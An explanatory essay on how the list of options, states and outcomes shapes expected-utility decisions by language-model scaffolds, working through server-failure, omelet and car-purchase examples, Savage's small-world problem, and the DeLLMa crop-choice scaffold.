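# How Language Models Frame Decisions by Listing Options and Outcomes

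## How the list of options and outcomes shapes an expected-utility calculation

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers in text. An agent is a language model set up to take actions, such as editing files or ordering a spare part. Developers call the ordinary program code around the model scaffolding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that lets a model use a calculator. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, also counts the fixed prompt as part of the scaffold. That wider sense is the useful one here, so "scaffold" means everything around the model that fixes the steps it goes through.

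Some scaffolds for making decisions have a model list the available options and possible outcomes, assign probabilities and values to the outcomes, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. DeLLMa, for example, asks a model to identify the unknown factors in a decision, then calculates expected utility. The calculation is well understood, but it ranks only the listed options, so the list determines much of the decision before the calculation starts.

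### Options, states and outcomes

An option, or act, is something the decision-maker could do. A state is a way the world might turn out that the decision-maker doesn't control. An outcome, or consequence, is what follows from one option in one state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone about to take a long walk. The options are to take an umbrella or leave it at home, and the states are rain and no rain. The outcomes are being dry but encumbered, being wet, and being dry with free hands. In a table of the decision, each row is an option, each column is a state, and each cell is an outcome. The states must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, which means that exactly one of them will turn out to be the case (Thoma, *Decision Theory*).

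Each state s gets a probability P(s), and each outcome gets a number, its utility U(a,s), for how good it is to have chosen option a if s is the case. The expected utility of an option is then the average of its utilities, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(a,s), summed over all the states s.

The rule is to choose the option with the highest EU(a) among the options in the table. Most of the problems start with this restriction to listed options, which usually goes unstated.

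An expected-utility calculation depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, as well as their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's umbrella case, the probability of rain is 0.6. If being encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being free and dry 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the same outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by ten, or adding fifty to each, doesn't change which option is best, so the size of a loss in points is meaningful only relative to the scale used.

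The formula also requires that the choice not change the probabilities of the states. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, gives fire insurance as a case where this fails, because people who have it may take less care, which makes a fire more likely. One can use a separate set of probabilities for each option, or define states that the choice does not affect. The example below uses the second approach.

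### A server that may fail

Suppose an agent looks after a company's aging server, which has a 0.3 probability of failing this month if left in service. The agent lists two options. "Replace now" is worth 60 whether or not the old server would have failed. "Keep running" is worth 100 if the server keeps working and 0 if it fails.

| Option | No failure (0.7) | Failure (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
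| Replace now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Keep running | 100 | 0 | 70 |

"Keep running" wins by 70 to 60, since 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. There is nothing wrong with the sum.

Now suppose the agent could also have made a full backup first and then kept the machine running. The backup takes some time and storage, so this option is worth 95 if nothing fails. If the machine fails, the data are safe and the company is back at work fairly soon, which is worth 70. The expected utility is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 = 87.5. That is higher than both listed options, so by leaving it out the agent lost 87.5 − 70 = 17.5 in expected utility.

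In general, the loss from omitting an option is the expected utility of the best option actually available minus that of the option chosen. This loss may well be zero. If the backup had taken so much work that the values were 75 and 50, the third option would have scored 67.5, and "keep running" would have won whether or not the third option was listed. Omitting one good option can lose a lot of expected utility, even though omitting dozens of poor ones can lose none, so the number of options on a list is a poor guide to its quality.

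This is easy to overlook because textbooks and laboratory experiments usually supply the options. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out that most experiments on decision-making give people a set of buttons or objects to choose from, whereas someone who has just missed a train has to think of ways to spend the time until the next one. They define an option as a represented candidate for action, meaning something the decision-maker has in mind and is considering. By that definition, visiting a museum that happens to be closed is still an option, though not a feasible one. In the server example, the backup was feasible but never became an option because the agent didn't think of it.

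### Splitting the failure state

With the same two original options, "failure" can be split into two outcomes. In a repairable failure, a technician swaps a part and the machine comes back with its data. In the other kind, the data is destroyed. Suppose the first has probability 0.2 and the second 0.1, which add up to the original 0.3. For a company that kept the machine running, a repairable failure is still worth 0, but losing the data is worth −200.

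| Option | No failure (0.7) | Repairable failure (0.2) | Data loss (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace now | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Keep running | 100 | 0 | −200 | 50 |

"Keep running" now scores 70 + 0 − 20 = 50 and loses. The probabilities are the same; only the table's grain (how finely it divides the states) has changed.

It would be a mistake to conclude that fine tables are right and coarse ones wrong. The coarse table went wrong because of the 0 in its failure cell. The proper entry is the average value of a failure, weighted by how likely each kind is once a failure has happened:

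(0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−200)) / 0.3 = −66.7.

With that number in the cell, the two-column table gives 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−66.7) = 50, exactly as the three-column table does. The tables agree because the probability of the lumped state F, multiplied by the average value within F, equals the sum of P(s) · U(a,s) over the cases inside F; the P(F) cancels. Thoma describes the general property, partition invariance, as a feature of Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. The theory gives the same advice however finely one divides the states, options and outcomes, as long as the lumped items have the correct utilities. Leonard Savage's older theory, the source of the table of options and states, lacks this property.

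Lumping outcomes together is harmless if and only if the lumped value is right, and getting it right is harder than it looks. Each option needs its own average, because a single column can combine different outcomes for different options. A failure is worth −66.7 on average to a company that kept running the machine, and 60 to one that had already replaced it. Two in three failures are repairable, so anyone who pictures a typical failure will picture a repairable one and write 0 instead of −66.7. To get −66.7, one must have already considered data loss or have records of what past failures cost on average. So even when the table lacks the finer distinctions, someone usually has to have made them to fill it in correctly.

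The two mistakes also interact. Suppose the backup restores everything, so that "back up and keep running" is worth 70 in either kind of failure. Its expected utility is still 87.5. But an agent working from the short, coarse list picks "keep running", which is really worth 50, so it falls short by 37.5. The inaccurate value in the failure cell accounts for 10 of this, because it made "keep running" look better than "replace now", and the missing option accounts for the other 27.5. On the coarse numbers, omitting that option seemed to lower expected utility by only 17.5, because an estimate of the loss from one gap in a list depends on the rest of the list, including its other gaps.

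### Four ways for a list to mislead

The frame of a decision consists of the options, states, outcomes and objectives that someone lists before any calculation. Objectives are the things the decision-maker cares about, and they determine the values of the outcomes. The server example has so far illustrated two faults in a frame, an omitted option and a misleading grain. The others are an omitted state and an omitted objective.

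An omitted state is a case that no column covers. Suppose the agent lists "no failure" and "repairable failure" but never thinks of data loss. Probabilities must add up to one, so if the agent keeps the two in proportion, they become 7/9 and 2/9. "Keep running" then scores 77.8, against 50 in the full table. This differs slightly from a misleading grain. The coarse table included data loss under "failure", so the right number in that cell would have corrected the score. When data loss is omitted, there is no cell to correct, and its probability goes to the remaining states, which makes the favoured option look safer than it did even in the coarse table.

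An agent that leaves out an objective will value the outcomes wrongly, even if it has listed all the options and states. Suppose the old machine no longer receives security updates and the company cares about its customers' privacy, but the agent has valued the outcomes only by money and working time. If the privacy risk takes 15 points off "keep running" in both states of the first table, its score drops from 70 to 55 and "replace now" scores higher. People often leave out objectives too, even in their own decisions. In the three studies reported in *Generating Objectives*, participants left out nearly half of the objectives that they later recognised as relevant to them, and they thought the missing ones were almost as important as the ones they had come up with.

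A frame should not contain everything. Bradley describes a trade-off between the quality of a representation and its efficiency: too sparse a table omits things the decision depends on, while a table listing every feature of the world would use up the decision-maker's time before they could decide. He counts a feature as relevant if the expected values of the options are sensitive to it. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella therefore needs to consider the chance of rain but not the chance of a dust storm on Mars. The test is sensible, but it misses the four faults because people can apply it only to features they have thought of.

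### Why checking the numbers does not help

Every table above passes an audit, since the probabilities add up to one, the products and sums are correct, and the agent picks the highest score. But the audit uses the same rows, columns and values as the agent did, so recomputing the first table would give 70 and 60 again. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983), a report on six years of experiments and theory at the University of Oklahoma, points out that a decision can be optimal in the model but not in the actual situation. Gettys treated the generation of options, states and outcomes as separate processes that come before the choice, and complained that decision theory had mostly taken the results of these processes as given. He thought this was probably a historical accident, because the modern theory came out of economics when psychology had little to offer on how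 people structure a problem.

Stricter tests of consistency have the same limit, because they also compare listed items with one another. They can check whether preferences run in a circle, or whether a choice follows from the stated probabilities. Bradley acknowledges that the principles of rational choice, as he develops them, impose only consistency, and he does not take it as his job to tell anyone "what the decision problem really is".

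The alternative to a consistency test is an answer key. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, distinguishes the two and notes that a perfectly consistent decision-maker may disagree with the key if its beliefs or values differ from those behind the key. But a key that only records which of the listed options an informed judge would pick is not much better at detecting omitted options, because the judge sees the same list. Some tests avoid this problem by making the list complete. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of models acting step by step, the model sees every admissible action with a description and never has to come up with one. This is a reasonable way to isolate the choice, but it works because a simulator or a database can enumerate the actions, and nobody can enumerate them for the company with the old server.

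Consistency checks catch real errors. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small language models to choose between acting and holding back, and stated the loss from each kind of mistake. The right rule is to act when the probability of the event is at least c₁/(c₁ + c₂), where c₁ is the loss from acting needlessly and c₂ the loss from failing to act when needed. When asked for a short answer without reasoning, every model contradicted the probability it had just stated in a quarter to a half of its decisions. Training on worked targets reduced these contradictions considerably.

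Their scheme applies to the server. Replacing a sound machine loses 100 − 60 = 40, and keeping one that fails loses 60 − 0 = 60, so the agent should replace the machine if the probability of failure is at least 0.4. The probability is 0.3, so a model that applied the rule perfectly would keep the machine running. If the failure cell holds the true average of −66.7 instead of 0, the second loss rises to 126.7 and the threshold falls to 0.24, so the same model would replace the machine. The test cannot show which of the two loss figures is right. Yamin and colleagues likewise write that their measures "certify coherence rather than accuracy".

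They also tested whether models notice missing information. In half of the cases, they withheld one or both costs and put an irrelevant sentence of the same length in the gap. Asked for a short answer, the untrained models correctly identified which cost was missing, if any, in only 11 to 43% of cases. After training, they did so in 85 to 99.7%. A scaffold could usefully include such a check. But a model can learn this skill because the problem always has the same form, with two options and a place for each cost, whereas nothing in a two-row table for the server shows that the backup is missing.

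A misleading level of detail in the list of outcomes is a partial exception, because a consistency check will find it if someone asks for a finer table as well as the coarse one. For example, a value of 0 for "failure" in the coarse table contradicts values of 0 for a repairable failure and −200 for data loss in the finer one. But the check depends on someone having already thought of data loss.

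## Savage's omelet and car purchase: the small-world problem

Any practical expected-utility calculation uses a simplified version of the decision, because nobody can list every option and every state. The American statistician Leonard Savage called the simplified version a small world and the full situation, with every distinction that could matter, the grand world. His 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* remains the classic derivation of expected utility from rules of consistent preference. In a few pages that later users of the theory seldom mention, he asks when a small world can stand in for the grand one. He did not find a satisfactory answer, but he did find that a small world can be flawed in a way that a check for consistent preferences will miss.

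### The sixth egg

Savage's best-known example is about making an omelet. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a second person, who has offered to finish the cooking, must decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten. If the egg doesn't go into the omelet, it will be wasted.

| Option | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
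| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

Savage anticipates two objections to this table. The first is that the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, which leaves the top right cell without a definite entry. Savage replies that the table then needs four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that culinary question. The second is that the cook may still have to decide what to do about breakfast if the omelet is ruined. Savage replies that the table then needs more options, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast" or the same plan with a trip to a restaurant instead of toast. The cook then chooses a complete plan at the start rather than making a series of decisions.

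So an incomplete table can be fixed by adding to it. Savage thought it obvious that adding states would work in general, and it does once somebody has raised the question. A cook who thinks of testing whether the egg floats in water, as old eggs tend to, can add a row for that test too.

Formally, Savage's tables can't lack options, because an option is any way of assigning outcomes to states. The omelet table's six outcomes and two states give 6² = 36 options, of which the cook can carry out three. Many of the rest are absurd, such as one that produces a six-egg omelet if the egg is rotten and destroys five eggs if it is good. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, sets missing options aside because sufficiently fine states and outcomes already imply a complete set of options. That is true of the formal set, but it doesn't help the cook much. The 36 options leave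 out the float test, because a glass to wash is not among the six outcomes, and the table doesn't show which options a person could actually bring about.

### Look before you leap

Savage summed up his approach with the proverb "look before you leap". Taken to its limit, it would require a person to consider, in minute detail, every possible policy for the rest of their life against every way the world might go, and to choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could do anything remotely like it. He thought we could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess by this principle, no matter how far we reasonably cut down the states and options first.

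The opposite proverb is "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage took it to mean tackling one fairly simple decision at a time, in a world small enough to make looking ahead possible. He wrote that he was "unable to formulate criteria" for choosing the small world, and suspected that the choice depends on judgment and experience that no sharp general principles could replace. He took some comfort in knowing that everyone has a lot of practice at it and that people mostly agree. A developer who has a language model draw up the table is assuming that the model's judgment is similarly good, which experiments can test.

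Savage did define how a smaller world relates to a larger one. A dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen can use a world with two states, and "the brown egg is rotten" then covers 2,048 states of the larger world. A smaller world groups the states of the larger one without leaving any out. Savage allowed people to drop a state only if they regarded it as virtually impossible. By this standard, the server table that included data loss under "failure" was a small world, but the list that never included data loss was not an acceptable simplification unless the agent had considered data loss and dismissed it as virtually impossible.

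### Jones buys a car

Later in the book, Savage asks what the outcomes in a small world are. In his example, Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money and go without a car. The simplest analysis treats the enjoyment from each choice as certain, but that enjoyment depends on later events. The convertible is fragile, and Jones will be glad of it only if he gets the long vacation he hopes to take in a warm part of the country. If someone in the family falls ill, he will wish he had kept the cash. If inflation is high, buying almost any durable good will have been better than buying none.

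Savage then has Jones choose between lottery tickets, each of which will win the sedan, the convertible, a thousand dollars or nothing. A state of this small world specifies which prize goes with each ticket. Each such state is a group of grand-world states, because the same draw is compatible with, for example, illness or good health, a vacation or no vacation. Each prize, even "nothing", is a grand-world option with an uncertain outcome. Owning the convertible, for instance, turns out well in some grand-world states and badly in others. The outcomes listed in a small-world table are therefore gambles, and Savage doubted that anyone could ever get close to describing a final outcome.

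The thousand-dollar cash prize is an opportunity to choose among many purchases. Savage suggested representing it by the best of them, at least as a first approximation. This is reasonable for a person who will find the best purchase, but it overstates the prize's value to someone who won't think of that purchase. So the value in a cell can depend on how good a list of options the decision-maker draws up later.

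*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) is the best-known critique of these pages, and Drechsler reproduces a table from it that refines the omelet example in the same way. The cook learns that a guest can taste whether eggs are less than 36 hours old. An omelet made only from fresh eggs is a "Nero Wolfe omelet", and any other is an ordinary one. A "six-egg omelet" could now be either kind, depending on whether the eggs are fresh, which the original table left out. This might not affect the decision. But if the sixth egg is more likely to be good when the eggs in the bowl are fresh, an omelet is worth more on average in the "good" column than in the "rotten" one. That kind of dependence causes the problem Savage discovered.

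### How the preferences can be consistent and the probability wrong

In Savage's theory, a person whose preferences satisfy seven postulates chooses as if they had assigned a probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, and maximised expected utility. Savage asked whether the same holds for preferences over the options in a small world. Three of the postulates carry over automatically from the grand world, but the other four need checking. One of these four requires that the order of preference between two prizes be the same whichever small-world event occurs, and another requires that the states be finely divisible.

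A small world that satisfies all seven postulates is a pseudo-microcosm. It is a microcosm, the kind Savage wanted, if every event also has the same probability as in the grand world and every prize has a utility equal to its expected utility there. Savage was somewhat surprised to find that the utilities in a pseudo-microcosm always meet this condition, but the probabilities may not.

Let g and h be two prizes, with h the better one, and let B be an event in the small world. P and E stand for probability and expected value in the grand world. The probability that the small world yields for B is

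Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

The term E(h − g | B) is the average advantage of h over g if B happens. Q(B) equals P(B) if this advantage is the same as the overall average advantage. If it is larger, Q(B) is too high.

Suppose that g is the sedan, h is the convertible, and B is the event that Jones gets the vacation, which has probability 0.5. The convertible is better than the sedan by 3 if he gets the vacation and by 1 if he doesn't, so its average advantage is 2. Then Q(B) = 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75.

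We can see where this number comes from by offering Jones two tickets. The first wins the convertible if the vacation happens and the sedan otherwise, so it is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 more than a guaranteed sedan. The second wins the convertible if a spinner stops within a marked fraction q of its dial, and the sedan otherwise. Because the spinner is independent of the vacation, this ticket is worth 2q more than a guaranteed sedan. Jones is indifferent between the tickets when q = 0.75. An observer who treats the convertible as a prize of fixed value will conclude that Jones thinks the vacation is 75% likely, when Jones thinks it is 50% likely.

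An observer would see no sign of a problem in Jones's preferences. They are never circular, Jones prefers the convertible with or without the vacation, and the probabilities for the spinner come out right. If the convertible had been worse than the sedan when there was no vacation, Jones's preference would have reversed, violating one of the postulates. So an observer can use the postulates to detect a prize that goes from good to bad, but not one that goes from very good to slightly good.

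Savage also gave an abstract example in which the grand-world states are the points of a unit square and each small-world state is a vertical line through the square. The prizes are zero and multiples of a single function h. If h equals 2x, where x is the distance from the left edge, the right half of the square has a grand-world probability of 0.5, but its small-world probability is again 0.75 because h is on average three times as large there as in the left half.

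Choices made inside the small world are still correct. A probability of 0.75 and an average advantage of 2 give the vacation ticket its correct value of 1.5, because the overstated probability offsets the understated advantage. Using one of these numbers without the other can cause errors. If Jones's adviser took the 75% as a forecast, they might pay up to 75 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if Jones gets the vacation, although the bet is worth only 50 cents.

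An agent that estimates probabilities separately, as a language model in a scaffold would, is prone to the opposite mistake. It may correctly give the vacation a probability of 0.5 but use the convertible's average advantage of 2, and so value the vacation ticket at 1. It would then wrongly prefer a spinner ticket with q = 0.6, which is worth 1.2, to the vacation ticket, which is really worth 1.5.

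Savage could identify some safe cases. In an ordinary lottery, the number drawn affects a person's life only through the lottery's rules, so a car is worth the same whichever number comes up. But he found no general test that avoided "taking the grand world much too seriously". He felt the danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm was remote, but admitted that the lack of a usable test was a reason for caution.

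"Remote" seems optimistic. Bradley gives the example of buying health insurance, where the value of money may depend on the buyer's health even though the decision looks purely financial. Money may be worth more to people in poor health, who have to pay for things they used to do for themselves, or less, if illness makes it harder to enjoy. Suppose money is worth three times as much to someone when ill, and the probability of illness is 0.1. By Savage's formula, the person's choices among policies would suggest a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. Savage's correction is to describe the outcomes so fully that their value no longer depends on health. Bradley points out that this would mean specifying the help available from family and friends, state and charitable services, and psychological wellbeing, which we can rarely do.

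### Shafer and Binmore on where the theory applies

Shafer thought there was no grand world for a small world to match, and called Savage's grand world "an outrageous fiction". In his view, people construct small worlds and the probabilities and preferences that go into them, rather than finding them ready-made. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good or bad, and in some cases a different kind of argument is more convincing.

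On Shafer's view, one asks how the decision in a table differs from a game of chance, rather than whether the table's probabilities match those of an infinitely detailed world, which nobody can check. In roulette, the rules fix the possible bets and results, and a chip is worth the same whether the ball lands on red or black. Jones's convertible differs from a chip because its value depends on the vacation. The server decision differs from roulette because no rulebook limits the company to two options. This approach lets one criticise a frame without knowing the correct one, though it gives no threshold at which the analogy becomes too weak to use.

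The economist Ken Binmore accepts Savage's theory, but only for small worlds. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), he argues that Savage intended this limit, and he compares modern Bayesians, who treat the theory as the rational way to decide everything, to people who apply flat geometry to a round earth. Flat geometry works for a small triangle drawn on the ground, whose angles add up to about 180 degrees, but not for a very large one.

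On Binmore's reading, a world is small if the decision-maker can consider in advance every piece of information that might arrive. The person asks what they would believe after each possible course of events. Their answers will probably be inconsistent, so they adjust them until they fit together, giving more weight to the ones they are more confident in. They have a set of probabilities to start from only after this adjusting, and Bayes' rule then just saves them from having to remember what they decided to believe in each case. The theory describes the end of this process and leaves out the adjusting, where most of the thinking happens. A scaffold that prompts a model for a list and then for probabilities might produce consistent numbers without anyone having done this adjusting.

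Binmore is somewhat stricter than Savage, who ridiculed only looking ahead without limit and thought that people could usually define a suitable small world. Binmore's restriction is still useful. It admits board games almost by definition but excludes scientific research, because nobody can guess which states future scientists will take seriously. Most decisions that people would want to hand to an agent are somewhere in between, and Binmore offers no test for how large a world can be before the theory stops being suitable.

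### Coarse tables and cautious decision rules

Another solution is to drop Savage's requirement that a prize have a fixed value. Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, credits Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory with "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds". The solution rests on partition invariance, which means that coarse and fine tables agree if the lumped values are right. In Jeffrey's version, an outcome's value can depend on the state it occurs in. The convertible's advantage can therefore be 3 in the vacation column and 1 in the other, which gives the vacation ticket its correct value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 without distorting the probability.

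It is a good solution to Savage's problem of how a correct coarse description could produce a wrong probability. But as with the server's failure cell, no one can fill in the right values without having thought of the vacation.

Partition invariance also depends on the rule for combining the numbers. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed risk-weighted expected utility, which lets a person give extra weight to worse outcomes. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive increase in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight on possible gains.

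Thoma and Weisberg's *Risk writ large* (2017) shows that lumping outcomes together can change the value this rule gives a gamble. A gamble with utilities 0, 1 and 2, each with probability 1/3, has a risk-weighted value of 0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. The two worse outcomes are equally likely, so lumped together they have a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4. The coarse gamble then gives 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, and its value is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. The total changes even though the lumped value was calculated with the same rule. Ordinary expected utility is 1 in both cases. The risk-weighted value changes because it depends on how bad the worst outcome is and how likely it is, and lumping alters both.

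Buchak accepts this and says people should apply the rule only to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything they care about. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this undermines the main reason for adopting the rule, which is that it allows the common preferences in the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, but Buchak's rule allows them if nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The certain million then scores 1 and the gamble 0.9901.

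But a million dollars doesn't guarantee a good life. Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of how well life might go after winning it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale where the million is worth 1. The gamble then scores 0.900 and the supposedly safe million 0.887, so the cautious preference disappears. Halving the standard deviation and making the person slightly more averse to risk could restore it, but this implies near-certainty that nothing in life will go wrong by the value of a million dollars or more. One possible reply, which they trace to Edward McClennen, is that people may decide for themselves how far ahead to look. In that case the list's level of detail is a free choice, and two people with the same beliefs, values and attitude to risk could reach different answers because they chose different levels. Anyone who builds caution into an agent's decision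 rule in this way also has to fix the level of detail.

### Possibilities that are not on the list

None of this gives an agent a way to handle possibilities it has not thought of. The theories that address this problem vary in how much they help.

Bradley begins with a milder problem, option uncertainty, where the decision-maker doesn't know what an option would lead to in a given state. For example, an umbrella may fail to keep its owner dry in the rain because it has holes or the wind turns it inside out. Savage would split the state "rain" into finer states until each option had a definite outcome in each one. Bradley objects that nobody can think of all the relevant conditions, and that the world may not be deterministic, in which case no description of the state would settle the outcome. A more modest approach is to use a broad outcome, such as "has an umbrella in the rain", and let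 its value reflect the uncertainty about what it involves.

The most useful approach for an agent with an incomplete list is to estimate the probability of each outcome directly, given the option. Someone can judge how likely they are to stay dry with an umbrella without listing the ways to get wet. In the server example, the agent could use records of similar machines that stayed in service to estimate the probability of losing data, even if it could not name any cause of data loss. It would still have to recognise data loss as a possible outcome. Drechsler warns that these approaches convert one kind of uncertainty into another and never remove it, because finer states need probabilities that the agent may not have, and broader outcomes have values that are harder to judge.

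Drechsler also distinguishes two kinds of omission. If a state is missing but its outcome is on the list, the agent can treat the omission as option uncertainty, since the outcome may follow from a state that is listed. If both are missing, the agent can't do this. Drechsler's example is the tsunami and nuclear meltdown in Japan. People knew what a meltdown was and would have given it some probability if asked, but most had not included it in their decisions. Drechsler argues that a person in this position cannot decide optimally, because "optimal" is defined only relative to a table.

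An agent that knows its list may be incomplete can add a column for "anything else". Bradley describes a businessman who cannot list the technologies that will determine the return on an investment, so he puts them in a catch-all state. This makes the list exhaustive, but he has no idea what would happen in that state or how likely it is. Bradley regards this as the most difficult challenge for Bayesian decision theory.

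A catch-all can still help an agent work out how bad the unlisted cases would have to be to change the decision. In the original server table, "keep running" beat "replace now" by 70 to 60. If "anything else" gets a probability of 0.05 and the other probabilities are scaled down to make room, the lead shrinks from 10 to 9.5. Replacing then wins only if the unlisted cases are, on average, more than 9.5 / 0.05 = 190 points worse for a company that kept the machine than for one that replaced it. That is a demanding condition but not an absurd one, since data loss was 260 points worse. The 0.05 is a guess, so an agent should try several values.

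After a surprise, Binmore proposes keeping the old probabilities and using them to set bounds on the new ones. The lower bound for a new event is the probability of the largest old event that lies wholly inside it, and the upper bound is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it. An agent that had given "failure" a probability of 0.3 and then learned that some failures destroy data would know only that the probability of data loss is between 0 and 0.3. The expected utility of "keep running" is then between 10 and 70, and replacing the machine is better if the probability of data loss is above 0.05. Binmore would evaluate such gambles with a weighted average of the two bounds. Replacing is better at the midpoint, 0.15, but keeping the machine is better if the upper bound has a weight of less than one sixth, and the theory doesn't specify the weight.

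The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for growing awareness, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When a new state joins the list, the old states' probabilities stay in the same ratio. If an agent had listed only "no failure" and "repairable failure", with probabilities 7/9 and 2/9, and then added data loss at 0.1, it would lower the others to 0.7 and 0.2. The rule prevents a discovery from upsetting judgments it has no bearing on, but it doesn't determine the new state's probability.

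Sometimes an agent can safely ignore what it hasn't thought of. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, work out conditions under which the best choice in a small world is also part of the best choice in the full one. They describe the world by a set of true-or-false propositions, some of which nature settles (a hurricane hits Galveston) and some of which the decision-maker settles (she buys flood insurance for her house in Houston). She is aware of only some of each kind. Let v be the utility from the part of the world she is aware of and w the utility from the rest. The conditions are that total utility has the form

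u = v + w + k·v·w,

where k is a constant and both 1 + k·v and 1 + k·w are always positive, and that the two parts of the world are probabilistically independent. The formula can be rewritten as 1 + k·u = (1 + k·v)(1 + k·w). With independence, the expected value of this product is the product of the two expected values, so whatever is best for the part she knows about is best whatever happens in the rest. If k is 0, total utility is just a sum and even independence is unnecessary.

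The conditions can hold, and Grant and Quiggin give the example of someone who adds up separate gains of money and whose attitude to risk doesn't change with wealth. But the conditions fail for the missing backup, which slightly worsens the outcome if the server keeps working and greatly improves it if the server fails. This is typical of omissions that matter, because a forgotten option often matters by changing what the listed ones lead to. The decision-maker can't check the conditions when choosing, since they concern things she is unaware of, but she can review her decision later. Grant and Quiggin call a series of decisions sequentially consistent if she would still endorse each of them after becoming aware of more possibilities, while disregarding any information that arrived after the decision. An agent that learned about backups in March could rerun its January decision with that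 option included and the January probabilities unchanged, to find out whether its short list had led it to a worse choice.

Grant and Quiggin also note that formal analysis makes the problem worse in one respect. Every proposition in it needs a probability and a place in the plan, so it usually includes few propositions, whereas a rough rule of thumb can include many loosely defined considerations. Drechsler mentions one such looser method, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's case-based decision theory, in which a person judges options by how they turned out in similar past problems. It needs no list of states, and it can allow for an unforeseen event to the extent that the event resembles a past one. Drechsler also describes David Kreps's model, in which people who expect surprises reveal it by preferring flexibility. That would give the company with the old server a reason to favour whichever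 option is easiest to reverse, even if nobody can say why they might want to reverse it.

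## DeLLMa: a scaffold that asks a model for the unknowns and then calculates

Savage left the choice of a small world to human judgment, whereas DeLLMa, short for "decision-making large language model assistant", gives part of that choice to a language model. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the scaffold and tests it on choosing a crop and a stock. The user supplies a goal, a list of options and some background text. The model supplies the unknown factors, their probabilities and a ranking of possible results, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. Because the user supplies the options, the model never has to think of one, and the scaffold cannot add one that the user forgot.

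### From a question to a choice in four steps

In the main example, a farmer in California with ten acres wants to know which fruit to plant next year to make the most profit. The options might be apples and avocados. The background text is a summary of a US Department of Agriculture market report from September 2021, with each fruit's average price and yield in California.

In the first step, the model names k unknown factors that could affect the goal and gives each a few plausible values. A state consists of one value for every factor, so if each factor has ℓ values, there are ℓ^k states. For apples and avocados, the factors are climate, supply-chain disruptions, and changes in the price and yield of each fruit. With three values each, these six factors give 3⁶ = 729 states. With all seven fruits in the study, there are 16 factors and 3¹⁶ states, or about 43 million.

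The farming prompt in the paper's appendix differs from this description, because it already lists all 16 factors and asks the model only for the three most likely values of each and how likely they are. Liu and colleagues explain that their code merges the first two steps, and that later versions should separate them. The farming results are therefore weak evidence about how well a model chooses factors itself.

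In the second step, the model rates in words how likely each value is. In the apple and avocado example, GPT-4 rated continued drought "very likely", a mild improvement in the climate "somewhat likely" and a significant improvement "unlikely". The code converts the six possible ratings to numbers, from 6 for "very likely" to 1 for "very unlikely". Liu and colleagues give this scale in the first version of the paper, from February 2024. The three ratings become 6, 4 and 2, and dividing each by their total of 12 gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

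This scale is crude. With three values per factor, each value's probability must fall between 1/13 (a 1 alongside two 6s) and 3/4 (a 6 alongside two 1s). An event with a true probability of 1% therefore gets at least 7.7% if it is listed and zero otherwise. Splitting one value into two also changes the probabilities, since each part gets its own rating.

The code calculates the probability of a whole state by multiplying the probabilities of its values, which assumes that the factors are independent. Liu and colleagues assume this to keep the computation simple, but it is false for fruit, because drought reduces yields and a poor harvest tends to raise prices. One of the sampled states in the appendix combines a significantly better climate with falling yields and falling prices for both fruits. That could happen, but it should be rarer than the multiplication implies.

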